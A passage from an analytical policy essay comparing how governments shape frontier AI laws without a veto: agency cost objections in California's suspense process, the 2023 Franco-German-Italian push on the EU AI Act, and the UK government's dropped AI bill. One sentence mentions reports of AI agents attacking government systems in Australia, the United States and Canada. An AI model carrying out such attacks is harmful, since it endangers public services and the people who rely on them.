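The objection matters because of a procedure called the suspense file. The appropriations committee in each chamber sets aside bills that would cost the state at least $50,000 and decides the fate of most of them in private, as Sabalow reported in *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process*. Twice a year, each committee announces which bills may move forward. One extra state employee could cost more than $50,000, so almost any AI bill that creates work for a state agency could end up in the suspense file.

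In August 2024 the two committees stopped about a third of the 830 bills on their lists, or roughly 275. That was more than Newsom vetoed all year. According to CalMatters, he vetoed about 16 percent of the 1,200 bills that reached him, or roughly 190.

Nobody knows how many of those bills failed because the administration opposed them. CalMatters writes that the Senate committee kills hundreds of bills a year, "often at the behest of the governor's administration". In 2024 some Democrats accused Newsom's officials of inflating cost estimates to stop health care bills. The administration said its figures were accurate. An accurate estimate can also stop a bill, particularly when the state has a deficit.

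No one seems to have published a success rate for bills that Finance opposes. The natural comparison would be with other bills on the suspense file. Micheli (2025) counted 432 bills on the Senate committee's list in May 2025, of which the committee held back 125, or 29 percent. Even if it had held back half of the bills that Finance opposed, the opposition might not be the reason, because Finance tends to oppose expensive bills, and a committee trying to save money would probably stop many of them anyway.

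### What agencies told legislators about AI bills

Clear examples of the California Department of Finance opposing an AI bill are hard to find. Other state agencies have given legislators cost estimates for several AI bills, usually without saying whether they wanted the bill to pass.

AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors, is the clearest case with a known outcome. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected the programme to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill stalled in the Senate in August 2025, but Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026. The cost may have contributed to the delay, but his signature shows that the estimate did not reflect lasting opposition from him.

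AB 1018 would have cost the state far more. It regulates automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring. The State Water Resources Control Board said the bill could cost it millions of dollars, according to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*. Business opponents quickly used such figures. In its *Floor Alert* (2025), CalChamber told senators to vote no because the bill would cost four state bodies nearly $80 million and others hundreds of millions more.

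The committee approved AB 1018 by 5–2 despite the cost. But senators narrowed the bill on 5 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Automated decision systems*. They excluded generative AI systems, added other exemptions and shortened the time that developers had to keep documents. Some of these changes may have saved the state money, but the last mainly helps developers, so industry lobbying probably explains at least part of the narrowing.

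SB 69 would have created a programme to build AI expertise in California's Department of Justice. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the department wanted 28 new positions, costing about $7 million a year, and said it could not carry out the bill without additional money. Legislators can't tell from this warning alone whether the department wants the bill to fail, because a department that supports a bill might also warn that it would get new duties without the staff to do them.

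Objections about cost are probably a bigger threat to bills on high-risk uses than to frontier AI bills. State agencies and public hospitals use automated systems, so a bill like AB 1018 can give them new duties. But they don't train frontier models, so the main cost of a frontier AI bill is an office to receive reports and enforce the rules. Developers can help pay for that office through a fee, as they will in New York. A sponsor who includes the fee in the first draft gives a finance department less to object to.

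### When staff opposition works

Staff opposition is most powerful when legislators believe the executive agrees with it. In Connecticut in 2024, concern from Governor Lamont's office made the House Speaker hesitate over SB 2 before anyone had explicitly threatened a veto.

However, staff can't guarantee that the executive will accept a bill they helped to shape. Senator Anna Caballero, who chairs the California Senate Appropriations Committee, regularly works with Governor Newsom's team, but in 2025 he vetoed seven of her bills, more than he vetoed from any other legislator. A sponsor who weakens an AI bill to satisfy an agency may therefore still lose it to a veto. It makes sense to first ask the governor's office whether the agency's changes would be enough to avoid one.

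Agencies' expertise also gives them influence that doesn't depend on the president's or governor's support. According to Patarino and colleagues, the executive branch has about 120 times as many staff as Congress, and staff in legislators' own offices stay for only three years on average. A sponsor may not know whether a proposed test for dangerous capabilities is practical, so an agency's warning that it isn't could be enough to get the test removed from the bill. Such objections are most likely to succeed when nobody else has the knowledge to challenge them, but sponsors can consult other people. Patarino and colleagues suggest former officials and Congress's own research bodies, and California had the working group that advised Newsom.

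Agency opposition can also help leaders who already want to stop a bill. Lorena Gonzalez, who once chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, said that chairs of other committees used to ask her to kill bills they had failed to stop themselves. Of the 2,403 California bills that died in the two-year session ending in 2024, only 25 lost because a majority voted no. A leader who wants to stop an AI bill without a public vote can cite an agency's cost estimate, and the sponsor will struggle to show that cost was not the real reason.

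Agencies have less influence when leaders want a bill to pass. AB 1018 got through committee despite very large cost estimates, and AB 1776 apparently did so despite Finance's open opposition. Without support from the president or governor, an agency can probably change details and cause delays more easily than it can defeat a bill with determined sponsors and supportive leaders.

Democratic committee chairs in Congress will soon receive comments on AI bills from officials who work for Trump. The chairs will probably give little weight to these officials' views on whether developers need regulation, but they may still need the Commerce Department's help to write workable definitions and reporting rules. Republican senators are more likely to treat a cleared letter from the department as a guide to what the president wants, and Democrats will need some of their votes.

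## Government opposition without a veto: the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no president who can veto its laws, and no British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. Governments in both places have still opposed binding rules for frontier AI developers. In 2023 three EU governments tried and failed to keep such rules out of the AI Act, although they may have softened the rules. The British government promised a law on the most powerful models in 2024 but has never introduced one, and Parliament has had no realistic way to pass a law of its own.

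### The dispute over foundation models

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote, then have to agree on the text. By autumn 2023, these institutions were in the final talks on the AI Act. Parliament wanted the act to put duties on developers of foundation models, then a common name for general-purpose AI models.

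In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Companies could choose whether to sign a code but would have to follow it once they had signed, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. There would be no sanctions at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) describes the codes as an interim arrangement, so the three governments had not ruled out binding rules later.

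France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks come from how people apply AI and not from the technology itself, according to The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation*. On this view, the law should regulate a bank that uses a model to assess loans but not the company that trained the model. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message on SB 1047. France and Germany also wanted to protect their own foundation model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which sought lighter rules.

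### One government short

The Council passes most laws by qualified majority, which requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). Governments representing more than 35 percent of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. The four-state minimum prevents a few populous countries from blocking laws by themselves, according to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers*.

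In 2023 Germany had about 84 million people, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, together 47 percent of the EU's 448 million. The other 24 countries had 53 percent, well below the 65 percent usually needed to pass a law. But the AI Act would still have passed if all 24 had voted for it, because three governments are too few to block a law.

A fourth government of any size could have completed the blocking minority, even Malta's, which represents little more than half a million people. Abstaining would have been enough, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against under this rule.

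The three governments could also have asked for a delay without the support of a fourth. A group of states that comes close to a blocking minority can ask the Council to postpone a decision and look for a solution, according to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*. The group needs only 55 percent of the population required to block, or about 19 percent of the EU's population (55 percent of 35 percent). A simple majority of governments can end the delay, according to Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*. Even a short delay would have helped the three governments, because European elections were due in June 2024 and a new Parliament might have wanted a different law.

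### What the three governments won

Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. All 27 governments endorsed the text the following February, and it entered into force in August 2024.

| Demand in the joint paper | Rule in the AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of conduct instead of duties in law | Duties in law, with codes of practice that companies can use to show compliance | Mostly failed |
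| Model cards that describe each model | Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | Met and exceeded |
| No sanctions at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but not until August 2026 | Won a delay, or at least got one |
| Rules for applications, not the technology | Duties on the model's developer, whatever the model's use | Failed |

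Under the act, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the European rules can apply to smaller models than SB 53 does.

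The act is milder than Parliament had asked for, because it reserves most safety duties for the most powerful models. It also exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties, which suited Mistral. But negotiators had been discussing separate tiers for more and less powerful models in October, before the joint paper, so the three governments did not cause the whole change. They more likely influenced the details, such as the role of the codes.

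Their position was also weaker than their share of the population suggests, because a blocking minority would have stopped the entire AI Act, including the rules on applications that they said they preferred. Like a president who dislikes one section of the defence bill, they could threaten to block the whole law over foundation models, but the other governments had reason to doubt that they would go through with it.

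Later opponents of the rules had an even harder task. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU criticised the draft code of practice for general-purpose models in a letter to the Commission. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply that August. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*, which the company has updated since 2023, says that European and national authorities now oversee enforceable rules with penalties.

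Governments that wanted no rules needed four votes to block the act before it passed, but they now need a qualified majority and Parliament's agreement to change it. The US government has no vote, so it has to persuade the Commission or member states, perhaps by linking AI to a trade dispute.

### How British governments control Parliament's time

A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the Commons' rules give its business priority on most days. Ministers announce their planned bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. They can leave a bill out without having to defeat it or explain what was wrong with it.

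Members who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but in the Commons these normally get only 13 Fridays a session. When time runs out on a Friday, a bill can still advance if nobody objects. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists several bills to which members shouted "Object" on 4 July 2025. The Commons postponed each one to another Friday without debate. The objectors are recorded only as "Hon. Members", although government whips often make such objections. Bills that require public spending also need a financial resolution, which only a minister can propose.

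Members have occasionally passed laws despite government opposition. In 2019 a cross-party group took control of the Commons timetable and passed a law to prevent Britain from leaving the EU without a deal, against the prime minister's wishes. This is the closest British equivalent to overriding a veto. But the government had lost its majority by then, whereas Labour won a very large one in 2024.

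### The bill that never came

Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, promised to seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would soon consult on the proposals. More than a year later his department had not consulted, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*, an opinion piece by a critic of the delay. A draft bill expected by the end of 2024 did not appear either.

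Ministers gradually stopped describing the law as a commitment. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, a science minister, wrote in a reply, *Artificial Intelligence: Public Consultation* (2025), that the government was "looking at the case for legislation". In November another minister answered a question about superintelligent AI by saying that AI was "already regulated in the UK", according to *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2025). The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, as Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted. It did include a bill that would let companies test new products, including AI, under relaxed rules.

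Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked in June why the government had dropped its promise in favour of regulating AI at the point of use. In the same debate, Baroness Alexander, also a Labour peer, said that the government feared impeding growth and pointed to the damage regulation had done in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July a minister told the Lords that the best approach was "context-specific regulation" for each sector, according to the official record, *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026). France, Germany and Italy had lost a similar argument in 2023.

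The bill did not return when Andy Burnham became prime minister. Burnham said he wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, but his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer can train on licensed material, and one that trains on unlicensed material is more likely to face a civil lawsuit than a criminal charge.

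Narayan's argument also does not address most of the problem. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, as the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out, and British copyright law does little to make those models safe for users in Britain. The Labour-majority committee found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it listed included incident reporting, whistleblower protection and any power to stop a model's release. California had enacted rules on the first two more than a year earlier.

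### What members tried instead

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to regulate AI across the economy. The Lords passed the first version in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. He introduced the second in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no stage after its formal first reading. Lord Tarassenko proposed a bill to make the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, independent by law, but he told the Lords that it was not drawn in the ballot for private members' bills.

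Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went much further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming human authorities, and it would create criminal offences. It would also let the government restrict earlier steps towards such systems. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The second reading, the first full debate, was due on 13 November. It is unclear whether the Commons reached the bill that day, but it had little chance of becoming law without government support.

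Sobel also tried to amend a government bill, a route that avoids the shortage of Friday time. In May he proposed adding a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers close data centres in an AI emergency. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government later rejected the idea, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports.

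In October, however, ministers proposed their own addition to the same bill. It would let them inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, with sanctions for companies that refused, according to Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The powers could extend to foreign developers whose models are important to services such as energy. Further regulations and a consultation would have to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, so ministers would decide later how strict the rules should be.

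Sobel may have helped bring this about. When the government refused to back his ban in September, it was already "exploring" narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. But the reports that autumn of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada explain it at least as well. Either way, ministers wrote the text themselves and chose a much narrower measure than the law promised in 2024.

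### How these cases compare with a veto

The European case closely resembles veto bargaining. If the three governments had found a fourth, they could have kept the existing law in place, as a president does with a veto. They publicly stated what they opposed and offered an alternative, as a typical statement of administration policy does. They then accepted a law that gave them only part of what they wanted. As in the cheap-talk model, they had told the other side what they disliked without committing to block the law.

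The main difference from a governor's veto is that none of the three governments could decide the matter alone. A governor only has to convince legislators that the veto threat is sincere. The three governments also had to convince the others that they could find a fourth vote. The support of one more country, even a small one, might have given them much more influence.

In Britain the roles in the bargaining model are reversed, because the government writes the bill and Parliament accepts or rejects it. In the earlier example, a legislature that wanted strict regulation could get a governor who wanted 3 to sign a bill at 6. If the governor had written the bill, he would have proposed 3, and the legislature would have accepted it as better than nothing. A British government that wanted moderate rules for frontier developers should therefore have been able to pass them. The government did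 not try, which suggests that it was fairly content with existing law or cared more about other bills.

The government may also have worried about losing control of the text of a frontier AI bill, since members can amend a bill once it is before them. In March 2026 the Lords voted 203 to 148, against the government's wishes, to make it an offence to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism, as de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. A government with a Commons majority can usually reverse such defeats, but doing so takes time and attracts attention. Ministers avoided having to deal with many amendments by not introducing a frontier AI bill.

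When Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill, he published objections that Wiener could consider when writing the next one. British MPs have had no veto message to answer and no government draft to amend, and more than two years after the King's Speech the UK still has no frontier AI law. A government that controls the parliamentary timetable can therefore stop a law with less publicity than a governor with a veto, and at least as effectively.

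That comparison assumes Parliament would have passed a law if given the chance, which is uncertain. The roughly 70 members who supported Sobel's ban are a small minority of the 650 MPs and several hundred peers. Many others might vote for a milder bill, but nobody knows how many because there is no government bill to vote on.
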